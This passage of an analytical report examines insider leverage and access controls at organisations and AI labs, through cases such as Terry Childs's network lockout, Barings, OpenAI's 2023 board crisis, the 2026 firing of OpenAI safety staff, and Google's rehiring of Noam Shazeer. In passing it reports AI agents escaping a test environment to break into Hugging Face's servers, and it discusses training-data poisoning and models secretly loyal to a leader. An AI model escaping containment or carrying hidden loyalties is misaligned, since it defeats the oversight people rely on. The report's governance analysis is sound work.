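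The network, which more than 65 departments relied on, kept running, but engineers could not diagnose faults, change settings or connect new departments. A planned power shutdown at the data centre on 19 July would have wiped the core router there, so the city postponed it. Outside consultants tried low-risk methods of getting in, then riskier ones, and failed. Police arrested Childs on 12 July, and a court set bail at $5 million. On 21 July, through his lawyer, he gave the passwords and the backup to the mayor, Gavin Newsom. They did not work at first, and the city regained control only after Childs supplied more information.

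The city spent $646,000 on consultants and used staff time worth $220,000. A jury convicted Childs of denying computer services to an authorised user. In 2010 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and in 2011 the court ordered him to pay about $1.49 million.

Childs argued that he had not denied service to any authorised user, because nobody left in the department after his reassignment was qualified to run the network. He also argued that the network had never stopped, and that a quarrel with an employer was not a crime. Some of his case was reasonable. Three experts agreed that it was unwise to give out a password over a speakerphone, and one said that managers do not normally need administrator access.

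But Childs could have given the passwords privately to Ybanez, who had used the earlier ones, or to Cisco. If no colleague was competent to run FiberWAN by July 2008, that was largely because he had shut them out for over a year. Accepting his defence would also let an organisation's key person decide who is qualified to replace him. The Court of Appeal held that California's computer crime law covers employees who misuse access that their employer gave them, as well as hackers who break in.

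### Unwilling and unable

Barings could have revoked Leeson's access but didn't. By July 2008, San Francisco was willing to revoke Childs's access, and its order had full legal force. But the city depended on Childs to obey it, because he still controlled the network after losing his authority over it.

The city was not yet in that position in the spring of 2007, when Tong could probably have restored Ybanez's access with a firm instruction and, if Childs refused, a few password resets. Like the managers at Barings, he was unwilling to act. His reasoning also fitted the *p* × *T* × *V* calculation, since he expected to lose some of Childs's work and thought the problem would end within nine months. He treated the result as fixed, but Childs became harder to remove with each change he made to the network, and a year later the city faced the consequences of Tong's choice.

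The city could have regained control without Childs by switching everything off on 10 July and starting again. An expert at the trial estimated that rebuilding the lost configurations would have cost $300,000, which is less than the city paid its consultants. But the city would have risked several days without a working network, so it chose to wait, and Childs's refusal held for 12 days.

Most AI labs are presumably more like Barings than San Francisco. Someone on the security team can close a researcher's account in minutes, so the main question is whether anyone is willing to. But whoever administers the account system could refuse to give others control of it, as Childs did with San Francisco's network.

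### Where the power came from

David Mechanic's 1962 article, *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations*, argues that people near the bottom of a hierarchy often get their way because their superiors depend on them for information, equipment or contact with other people. The dependence is greater when the subordinate knows things the superior doesn't and would be hard to replace. In one of his examples, ward attendants at a mental hospital defeated a reform. The doctors stayed only briefly and disliked administration, so the attendants did much of it for them and in return had a say in how the hospital treated patients. If a doctor broke the bargain, the attendants withheld information and stopped shielding him from patients' requests.

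Tong's position was very similar. He got a nearly finished network, and in return he did not press Childs about the passwords. The theory also fits the London managers, who knew little about derivatives and left the details to Leeson. It fits Leeson less well on one point, because he was not hard to replace. He had lost money almost from his first day, and only false accounts made him seem irreplaceable. So a subordinate's power seems to depend on how hard his superiors think he is to replace, as it would have for the Fogbank crew.

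Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described a more deliberate strategy in *Management Entrenchment* (1989). A manager can put the firm's money into projects that are worth more under him than under anyone else. If a division would earn $50 million a year under its current head and $40 million under the best available successor, the shareholders will tolerate up to $10 million a year in extra pay, perks or bad decisions before it is worth replacing him. This gives him a reason to choose projects that widen the gap, even when others would be better for the firm.

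Childs widened the gap between what the network was worth with him and without him. He argued against giving any of the work to outside firms, which kept the knowledge of the network with him. His later steps went beyond the theory, because erasing the routers' stored configurations made the network worth much less without him but no more valuable under him. Prosecutors told the jury that he wanted job security and knew he could not pass the criminal background check that the police part of the network required. Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. That explanation has some basis, since he had raised security concerns about one department's device in 2007. But he did not mention security when he refused to give up the passwords on 9 July, and his copyright application had put confidential details of the network in a public library.

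The theory of entrenchment explains Leeson badly, because he held on to both trading and the back office to hide his losses. A manager who wants to be expensive to replace needs his employer to know what his departure would cost, but Leeson needed Barings not to look at his work. He would have had to keep the back office even if Barings had known many traders as good as he was.

Economists had usually traced power inside a firm to ownership of its assets. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales add a second source, *access*, which is the ability to use or work with a critical resource such as a machine, an idea or a person. Access does not make an employee an owner, but it lets her specialise in the resource until she is valuable to whoever owns it, and she always has the right to take her labour elsewhere.

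This describes an AI researcher with years of practice on one lab's training runs better than it describes either Leeson or Childs. San Francisco wanted Childs's passwords, not his labour, since it was moving him to other work. He was free to resign and take his knowledge of the network with him, but the passwords belonged to the city and he had no right to keep them. When the city got them back, other engineers took over within days, although work to restore the network went on until late November. The city could therefore replace his skills fairly quickly, and his hold over it came almost entirely from the passwords.

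Leeson's critical resource was the bank's money. London and Tokyo sent him US$835 million in January and February 1995 without matching his requests to any known positions. That access let him do enormous harm, but he never specialised in anything Barings needed, so under the theory he would have had very little bargaining power. This fits the evidence, since no one reports that he bargained. An employee without leverage, even a junior one who is easy to replace, can still ruin an organisation that gives them access without supervision.

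Rajan and Zingales also consider how many people should have access to a critical resource. If a firm lets several people work with it, none of them has much power over it. But any remedy that spreads access also gives each person less reason to specialise, because colleagues could do the same work and the firm would not have to reward any one person for it.

### Two weeks away

Banks have long used mandatory leave to guard against people like Leeson. In 1996 the US Federal Reserve advised them to keep staff in sensitive jobs away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks each year, with no electronic access to their work. Most frauds need constant attention from the person committing them, so a stand-in is likely to notice discrepancies.

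Leeson had to attend to his fraud almost every day, altering prices, answering questions about funding and having documents shredded. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to Barings about a US$116 million shortfall in the deposits for account 88888, and noted that nobody in the office had been able to explain the problem while Leeson was away. Jones let Leeson draft the reply. When Leeson disappeared for good six weeks later, his colleagues found the account within hours, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. The inspectors in Singapore thought that Barings could still have avoided collapse until February, so two weeks of enforced leave at any time in 1994, with a competent stand-in, would very probably have saved the bank.

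Compulsory absence also reduces dependence, because the employer needs someone else who can do the job for two weeks. Barings said it had no work for an experienced back-office manager, but compulsory absence would have required it to find one. A stand-in who does the job for two weeks every year also becomes a trained deputy, which shortens *T*.

Leave helps, however, only if someone else does the work with full access while the absent person has none. Before each of his extended absences, Childs gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened so that Childs would not suspect him of changing anything, and nobody ever found out whether the passwords were right. Childs could also get into the network from anywhere with his laptop.

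Mandatory leave would probably help an AI lab more with dependence on one person than with tampering. Leeson's secret account would have come to light if he had stopped tending it. But a researcher who has slipped a few hundred bad examples into a training set can take a month's holiday, and the examples will still be there when the next run starts. A stand-in might find them only if her job included checking the data. She would quickly find out, though, whether anyone else could keep the run going. The lab could learn this in a quiet period between large runs, when a beginner's mistakes do less damage.

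### Passwords that several people hold

San Francisco responded by making the network a team project. By the time of the trial, the new principal engineer and several others had administrator access, and the configurations were again backed up on a server they could reach, so the others could carry on if one of them refused to cooperate.

Shared passwords prevent a lockout like Childs's but slightly increase the risk of misuse like Leeson's, because each extra holder can do damage alone. Requiring two people to approve every sensitive action stops a lone wrongdoer, but if there are only two approvers, either of them can block everything. A system can avoid both weaknesses by requiring approval from any *k* of *n* people. Then *k* people have to conspire to misuse it, and *n* − *k* + 1 people, the bus factor for access, have to leave or refuse before the organisation is locked out.

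| Rule | Needed to misuse the system | Needed to lock everyone out |
|---|---|---|
| One person has the password | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 |
| Both of two | 2 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Any three of five | 3 | 3 |

The city went from two password holders to one because Childs could change the passwords without anyone's agreement. The rule therefore has to cover changes to the list of holders as well as ordinary work. Somebody also has to test each holder's access from time to time. Tong learned by chance that Ybanez had been shut out, when a department had a problem while Childs was away.

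A second approver is useful only if they understand what they are approving. San Francisco's network was made of standard Cisco equipment, which several of the city's engineers could learn to run. If only two people on a training team can judge a change to a running model, and any two of five must approve it, the other three will probably follow whichever expert is asking. The lab would have to train them first, which takes longer than issuing passwords but would also make either expert replaceable.

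## OpenAI, November 2023: staff reverse a board's decision

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, with immediate effect. It acted faster than Barings, which never took away Nick Leeson's extra powers, and San Francisco, which waited 12 days for Terry Childs's passwords. But by the following Tuesday night the board had agreed to take Altman back, because almost all the staff had threatened to leave.

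Formally, the directors needed nobody else's consent to dismiss Altman. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its board governed both. Neither the staff nor investors such as Microsoft had a vote. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

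### From Friday to Tuesday

The board said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman lost his post as chairman and quit the same afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

Three senior researchers resigned that night: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led the team that assessed dangers from future models; and Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years. OpenAI's published credits for GPT-4 list Pachocki as the overall lead of pretraining, Sidor as a deputy lead and Brockman as the lead for infrastructure, so the company lost three leaders of its most important training run in one day.

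Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. According to press reports, they had also asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to come back and run OpenAI, but he declined.

Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft "together with colleagues" and promised them the resources they needed (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023).

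The staff letter began circulating on Monday. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signatories wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They said they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had a job for every employee, unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also claimed that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, according to the Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

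The first reports, such as Tech Monitor's (2023), gave 505 signatures. McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* recorded the count as it rose during the day, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave the final figure.

| Monday 20 November | Signatures | Share of 770 staff |
|---|---|---|
| First reports | 505 | 66% |
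| 11:45 am | over 650 | 84% |
| 2:11 pm | over 700 | 91% |
| 6:58 pm | over 737 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

Sutskever, who had helped to organise the dismissal, was among the first 505, and so was Murati. That left three directors holding out.

They settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was the other new director. The staff did not get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

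### What the directors knew and expected

Much of what outsiders know about the board's reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Toner testified that the cause was a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor" and his "resistance of board oversight", rather than any single event (Fortune, 2026). For example, she said she learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

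Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence against Altman, and his document ran to 52 pages. He had talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati testified that Altman had created chaos and at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times's *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

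Yet both of them signed the letter. Sutskever said in court that he had wanted to save the company from destruction. His signature is evidence of what he expected to happen to OpenAI if Altman stayed away, but weak evidence of whether he trusted Altman. The same is presumably true of many others among the 747 who signed.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had given important partners no notice, had not let Altman answer their concerns,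 and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement. But the finding about expectations fits what the board did, since it had no permanent successor ready and never explained its decision in detail. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's supposed lack of candour and called the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But his complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right about Altman.

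### Why the threat worked

The staff threatened to leave OpenAI for Microsoft. Nobody threatened to lock the company out of its systems or take the weights, so privileged access played no visible part.

Observers have offered four explanations of why the staff were able to reverse the board's decision. One is that a few researchers had knowledge that OpenAI could not replace. Three leaders of the GPT-4 training run had resigned by Friday night, but their resignations alone did not change the decision. The directors held out for four more days and appointed a new chief executive. This is imperfect evidence against the explanation, because a board won't feel the loss of a pretraining lead over a weekend, and the three were willing to come back if Altman did.

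The number of staff who threatened to leave explains the reversal better than their rare knowledge does. If everyone who signed had left, OpenAI would have had 23 employees to run a service with about 100 million weekly users. Losing that share of its staff would have crippled a supermarket chain too, though most supermarket staff do not have rare knowledge. Many of the 747 signatories worked in sales, law, support or ordinary software engineering, where OpenAI could have replaced any one of them in a few weeks or months. It could not have replaced all of them at once, partly because few people would have been left to teach the newcomers, and it would have lost what Collins calls collective knowledge.

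Microsoft's offer made the threat by 747 people believable, since few people will give up a salary to defend their boss. The order of events suggests that the offer mattered. Nadella made his announcement late on Sunday, and the letter that circulated on Monday cited Microsoft's promise. Microsoft's chief technology officer later promised publicly to match the signatories' pay. Salesforce also made OpenAI's researchers an offer (Search Engine Journal, 2023).

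Researchers who leave a lab normally lose access to its computers and code. OpenAI staff who moved to Microsoft could expect to continue roughly where they had stopped, because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's machines and Microsoft had extensive rights to its technology. Nadella said that week that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared.

The offer also weakened the board's case for holding out, even judged by its duty to humanity. If there was a 0.5 chance that most staff would leave, and their leaving would destroy 80% of a company that investors valued at about $86 billion, the expected financial loss was 0.5 × 0.8 × $86 billion = $34.4 billion. OpenAI's directors were supposed to put humanity's interests above money, so if leaving Altman in charge was dangerous enough, losing the company could in principle have been the better result. But the staff and their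 work would have moved to Microsoft under Altman, where the nonprofit board would have had no say over them. Holding out would probably have ended the board's oversight and slowed the technology very little.

The last explanation is money. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at roughly three times the company's valuation from earlier in 2023, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. In a 2024 interview, Toner named this as one reason staff supported his return, along with loyalty to their teams and fear for their jobs. She thought they were also afraid of crossing Altman and had heard, wrongly, that the company would end unless he returned immediately.

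The sale can explain why staff wanted Altman back, but not why the board had to give in. It even made the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft a little less believable, because anyone who left stood to lose the sale. No survey of the signatories exists, so how much each motive mattered is a guess. The last hundred or so signatures in the table are poor evidence of what those people believed, because once two-thirds of the company had signed, an employee risked little by signing and perhaps something by not signing.

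The evidence suggests that the staff prevailed because so many of them threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Rare knowledge probably mattered indirectly, by making OpenAI's researchers valuable enough for Microsoft to extend its offer to the whole company. Brookings put the pay of standout researchers at $5 million or more a year, and a need for other staff, such as lawyers, would not explain offering jobs to 770 people in one night.

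The case therefore supports the fourth step of the argument, that dismissing someone can do more harm than an organisation will accept, and part of the fifth, that staff can refuse a control. It gives little support to the first two steps. Altman did not train models. He was hard to remove because of his relationships with staff and investors, which fits Mechanic's observation that people gain power by controlling contact with others. Sutskever's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 is also evidence against the first two steps, because Pachocki succeeded him as chief scientist and the company went on releasing leading models.

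### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Unlike in November 2023, no colleagues are known to have threatened to follow them, and OpenAI did not take them back.

The background was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang was a programme manager who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

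OpenAI says an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It has denied that the dismissals had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it has not publicly described any of them.

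Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak has said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he considered his job. According to the letter, internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time" and he tried to follow them as they stood.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable to human monitors. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers, some directors and senior executives informed.

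Wang's case concerns her access to an executive's email account, which she had for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end the access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and, by her account, reported it to the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

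Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers' account is much more specific, and Wang's could be checked against IT records. But the researchers are choosing what to tell, and a company may have good reasons not to publish the details of a confidentiality breach. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its control on privileged access worked as it should, and it was good that the three could not resist it. If the researchers' account is accurate, the company removed them for doing the checking it had hired them to do.

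Either way, Korbak and Balesni had no leverage, though they were probably hard to replace. Korbak had worked on the cause of a drop in how well OpenAI could monitor its newest models, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Few people have that experience, so the replacement time *T* may be long. But the monthly loss *V* is small, because customers go on paying whether or not somebody is studying the model's reasoning. Much of the harm from weaker monitoring falls on outsiders, so a researcher can be nearly irreplaceable to the public without being a key person to the company.

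Timing also mattered, because the staff in 2023 could threaten to leave while they still worked at OpenAI. Korbak learned of OpenAI's decision at a meeting with the head of safety, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By the time the three could appeal to their colleagues, they no longer had any work to withhold. They also had no rich backer, and the chief executive whose return had united the staff in 2023 was now running the company that dismissed them.

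Many colleagues shared their concerns. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development, had 1,171 signatories from AI companies. The researchers count 394 from OpenAI, including Pachocki. But the signatories did not threaten their employers, and risking their jobs over three dismissals whose reasons they did not know would have been a much bigger step.

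Wang urged employees to take a stand. The researchers closed their letter with the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which hundreds of staff had posted in support of Altman in 2023. OpenAI does depend on its staff as a whole, but that did not protect three of them.

### The power to walk out as a safeguard

There is a serious argument that staff leverage is one of the few things that restrain the people who run AI labs, though this report has so far treated it as a danger to be controlled.

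The Brookings commentary argues that executives have to listen to top researchers, who are scarce and whose loss could be fatal to a lab. Staff often have different priorities from their leaders, with less pride invested in past decisions and less reason to maximise the share price. They also see flaws early because they work directly on the technology, and they can act much faster than legislators. The commentary calls them society's "first line of defense and its last" and recommends that they organise, for example by electing a board member or forming a works council that executives must consult.

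Staff have sometimes used this power as Brookings hopes. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues more generally that anyone who wants to seize power illegitimately has always needed help from many people, such as soldiers who obey orders and officials who carry out decisions. Some of them may refuse, and a leader who expects refusal may never give the order. If AI systems can do this work, the leader no longer needs those people. The paper's main concerns are AI workforces loyal to the head of a company or state, loyalties hidden inside models, and small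 groups that alone control the strongest systems.

At a lab, this protection depends on people doing the ordinary engineering work. A chief executive who wanted a model secretly loyal to him would today need people to prepare the data, run the training and test the result. Any of them could refuse, leave or tell someone. If AI agents did all of that work, he might not need to persuade anyone.

Brookings uses the November revolt as an example of what staff can do, but it fits the argument awkwardly. OpenAI's board was meant to oversee the chief executive, and it complained that he resisted oversight. The staff used their power to restore him, and the directors who left were the ones who had tried to restrain him. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, described these directors to Fortune (2024) as the board members who focused on the safety of highly capable AI. He also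 described a "chilling effect" that later discouraged people from publishing research on the risks of such AI.

Given what the staff knew on 20 November, one can fairly argue that the board deserved to lose and that they were checking an unaccountable authority. The board's members had refused to explain themselves to 770 people whose livelihoods they had put at risk, and the law firm later found that they had not given Altman a chance to answer. But by then the staff were choosing between their employer's survival and the word of four directors, and a group in that position will nearly always choose survival. Staff power seems most likely to work when it protects the company, and least likely when safety would cost the company money. Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson in a 2024 article in The Economist, arguing that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure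 of profit and that governments have to regulate them.

Competition limits the safeguard further. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If the staff of one lab forced it to stop a dangerous project, a rival might carry on, and the staff would have given up their shares to little effect. This is a good reason to ask governments for help, as *Pacing the Frontier* and its signatories did.

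### How many people have to agree

Mass refusal and key-person leverage are easy to confuse because both depend on the harm that losing staff would do. Mass refusal requires many people with different interests to agree, so one person's grudge or ambition cannot cause it. A researcher who cannot be replaced can refuse for any reason, and her colleagues cannot outvote her. Dependence on a few people also restrains a chief executive, but it is therefore a poor substitute for dependence on many.

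The rule for shared passwords gives a rough measure of the difference, with staff in place of password holders. If OpenAI in 2023 could have kept going with any 300 of its 770 staff, it would have taken 770 − 300 + 1 = 471 refusals to stop it. The letter had passed that number of signatures by the time of the first reports. If AI agents had reduced the number of staff needed to 23, it would have taken 770 − 23 + 1 = 748 refusals, one more than the letter's 747 signatures.

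Real staff are not interchangeable, and some of those 23 would have to know how to keep the models running. But a chief executive could choose them in advance for both loyalty and skill, and agents would shorten the wait for replacements. In a hypothetical lab where a walkout cuts output by 95% for 12 months, the loss is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 months of output. If agents keep 60% of the work going and help train new staff in 4 months, the loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 months, which a determined leader could accept.

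As far as outsiders can tell, AI has not yet taken away staff's bargaining power at any lab. AI agents can already partly substitute for researchers, but the labs still compete fiercely for people. If the trend continues, staff will lose their bargaining power gradually, starting with the many people whose work is easiest to hand over to AI. A few senior researchers will keep theirs longest, so for some years they may be the only staff whose refusal can constrain a lab.

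Staff could use the power they have now to obtain rights that do not depend on anyone needing their labour. An elected director keeps a vote even if agents write all the code, as long as the owners cannot easily abolish the seat. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to build some of the refusal into the models, so that they follow the law and reject orders to help someone seize power illegitimately. That protects against a chief executive only if he cannot quietly retrain the models, so other people must still be able to inspect the training.

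Employees will also still see what the agents do, at least while humans review it. One person who tells an auditor or a regulator about a hidden instruction can do more than hundreds who threaten to resign, even if she is easy to replace. But a company can take this power away in an afternoon by closing her account and collecting her badge. This is why the dispute over Korbak's conversations with METR matters beyond the three people involved. He and his colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's September 2026 promise to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Evaluators with their own access would not have to rely on employees willing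 to risk their jobs, although OpenAI would still decide how much the evaluators could see.

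## Google and Noam Shazeer, 2021 to 2026

Google's disagreement with Noam Shazeer cost it far more than dismissing three safety researchers cost OpenAI. Shazeer and seven colleagues wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He resigned in 2021 after Google refused to release his chatbot. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back to help lead Gemini, its main family of AI models. He left again in June 2026 to join OpenAI.

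### A refused chatbot and a return

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and first improved the search engine's spelling correction. He later helped develop *mixture of experts*, a design that reduces computation by using only part of a large model for each token, according to Moyo's *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (2026). In 2021 Google refused to release Meena, a chatbot he had worked on, citing safety concerns, according to Tangermann's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Get a Single AI Researcher Back*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Shazeer and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, then left and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate famous people and fictional characters.

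OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year later. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who played a key role in bringing Shazeer back, has since said the company was too timid about releasing AI applications, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

By the summer of 2024 Character.AI had raised about $150 million, and investors had last valued it at around $1 billion, according to Quartz. Bigger rivals had moved into its market, and Huang reported in *Character, a Chatbot Pioneer, Mulls Deals With Rivals Google and Meta* that Character.AI was considering partnerships with both companies. It signed with Google in August.

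Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid Character.AI $2.7 billion in cash and cancelled its convertible instruments, which could have become shares in the start-up, according to Alphabet's quarterly report (Alphabet, 2024). In return it hired some of the staff and got a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's then-current language model, so Character.AI could sell the same rights to others. About 30 colleagues moved with the founders, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. The start-up's investors sold out at a price that valued it at $2.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025), and Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake.

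Google then made Shazeer a technical lead of Gemini alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, as The Star's *Google appoints former Character.AI founder as co-lead of its AI models* (2024) reported.

Google held Shazeer to its ordinary rules despite the large sum it had paid to get him back. In 2025 he argued with colleagues on Google's internal forums about transgender identity, the Gaza conflict and other subjects, and Google deleted his posts, according to The Information. He stayed for roughly another year. Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese business site, maintains that new chat products still had to pass months of reviews by several departments, and that this contributed to his second departure. He gave no reason in his own announcement. If Huxiu is right, Google kept its release controls even for him, which counts against the fifth step of the argument,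 that key people can refuse or shape controls. But these rules concern forum posts and product launches, and Google has not described what access Shazeer had to Gemini's training code and weights, or who reviewed his changes.

### What the $2.7 billion paid for

People at Google told The Wall Street Journal that Shazeer's return was the main reason for the payment. Alphabet's accounts are consistent with that. Alphabet recorded $413 million of intangible assets and $2.7 billion of *goodwill*, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. The two add up to more than the cash, presumably because the cancelled instruments also counted towards the price. Accounting rules do not let a buyer list the staff it gains as a separate asset, so their value ends up in goodwill. The identifiable assets, such as the licensed technology, made up about 13% of the total (413 ÷ 3,113).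 The people Google hired could account for at most the other 87%, since goodwill also includes any other benefit Google hoped for.

Google is unlikely to have wanted Shazeer back for his best-known ideas, because he had published them years earlier while working there. He had since learned new things from three years of running chatbots for the public, and some of that knowledge was presumably built into the model that Google licensed from Character.AI. But the license was not exclusive, so Character.AI could also license the model to Google's rivals.

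His judgement is a better candidate, since he had helped invent the Transformer and had wanted to release a chatbot before ChatGPT existed. Christopher Manning, who directs Stanford's AI laboratory, was sceptical about the sum and asked The Wall Street Journal, "Is he 20 times as good as other people?" A research lead could be worth that much without being 20 times as good, because his decisions affect how well a company uses a very large budget. Alphabet planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to a CNBC article quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026), and $2.7 billion is 1.3% of that. A lead who made the spending 1.3% more productive for one year would have covered the $2.7 billion. However, much of Alphabet's spending is unrelated to training Gemini, and Google's other researchers would have made many of the same good decisions without him.

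Shazeer's colleagues must have been worth something too. An equal split of the price among the two founders and about 30 others would be about $84 million each, and it is hard to believe that most of them were worth that much. But a group that moves together keeps its shared habits, as the people who left OpenAI for Anthropic did.

Google may also have paid to keep Shazeer away from Meta. In an auction, the winner pays slightly more than the next bidder would have, whatever the winner thinks the prize is worth. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Meta made an offer, or how much it was. The US Justice Department later began a civil investigation of the deal, and Fortune reported that officials were examining whether partnerships with AI start-ups give the largest technology companies an unfair advantage.

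Shazeer was free to resign from Character.AI and take a job at Google, but doing so would have meant abandoning his company and its investors, and probably ruining the value of his own shares. Most of the $2.7 billion Google paid presumably went to shareholders to make up for losing the people they had backed, so it is a poor guide to what he could have earned as an employee.

The price gives a rough check on *V*, the monthly value of a key person, which was $100 million in the invented example of a lab and its post-training researcher. If Google expected Shazeer to stay for four years, it was paying about $56 million a month for the whole package. He announced his departure after about 22 months, which raised the figure to $123 million. The invented figure therefore looks plausible for a very few people, although these sums reflect what Google was willing to pay, not what it gained.

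Other researchers could conclude from the deal that leaving pays better than staying. Shazeer left after losing an argument, and Google's deal to bring him back made him much richer than he probably would have been had he stayed. A manager who refuses a senior researcher's request now has to consider that rehiring her later may mean paying her next employer as well.

Character.AI lost both founders and much of its research team. Its general counsel became interim chief executive, and most of the staff stayed. According to VentureBeat, the company said it would invest in post-training and use either its own or outside models. It had needed to pretrain models itself when it started, but by 2024 it could get good ones elsewhere. This let it make up for the lost know-how without replacing the people who left, and it still existed in May 2025. Google can't do the same, because its business depends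 on having a model as good as anyone's.

### Gemini without its technical leads

Shazeer announced in mid-June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, which was preparing to go public. OpenAI's Mark Chen said that Shazeer would lead its research on architecture, the basic design of its models. A day later, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*).

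On 5 August Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years. He, Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le founded Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). All three technical leads named in 2024 had now left or announced that they were leaving. The same day, Demis Hassabis gave up daily management of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

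| Who left | Known for at Google | Destination | Weeks from announcement to Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | Technical lead of Gemini | OpenAI | 19 |
| John Jumper | AlphaFold | Anthropic | 19 |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist, technical lead of Gemini | Discovery Loop | 12 |
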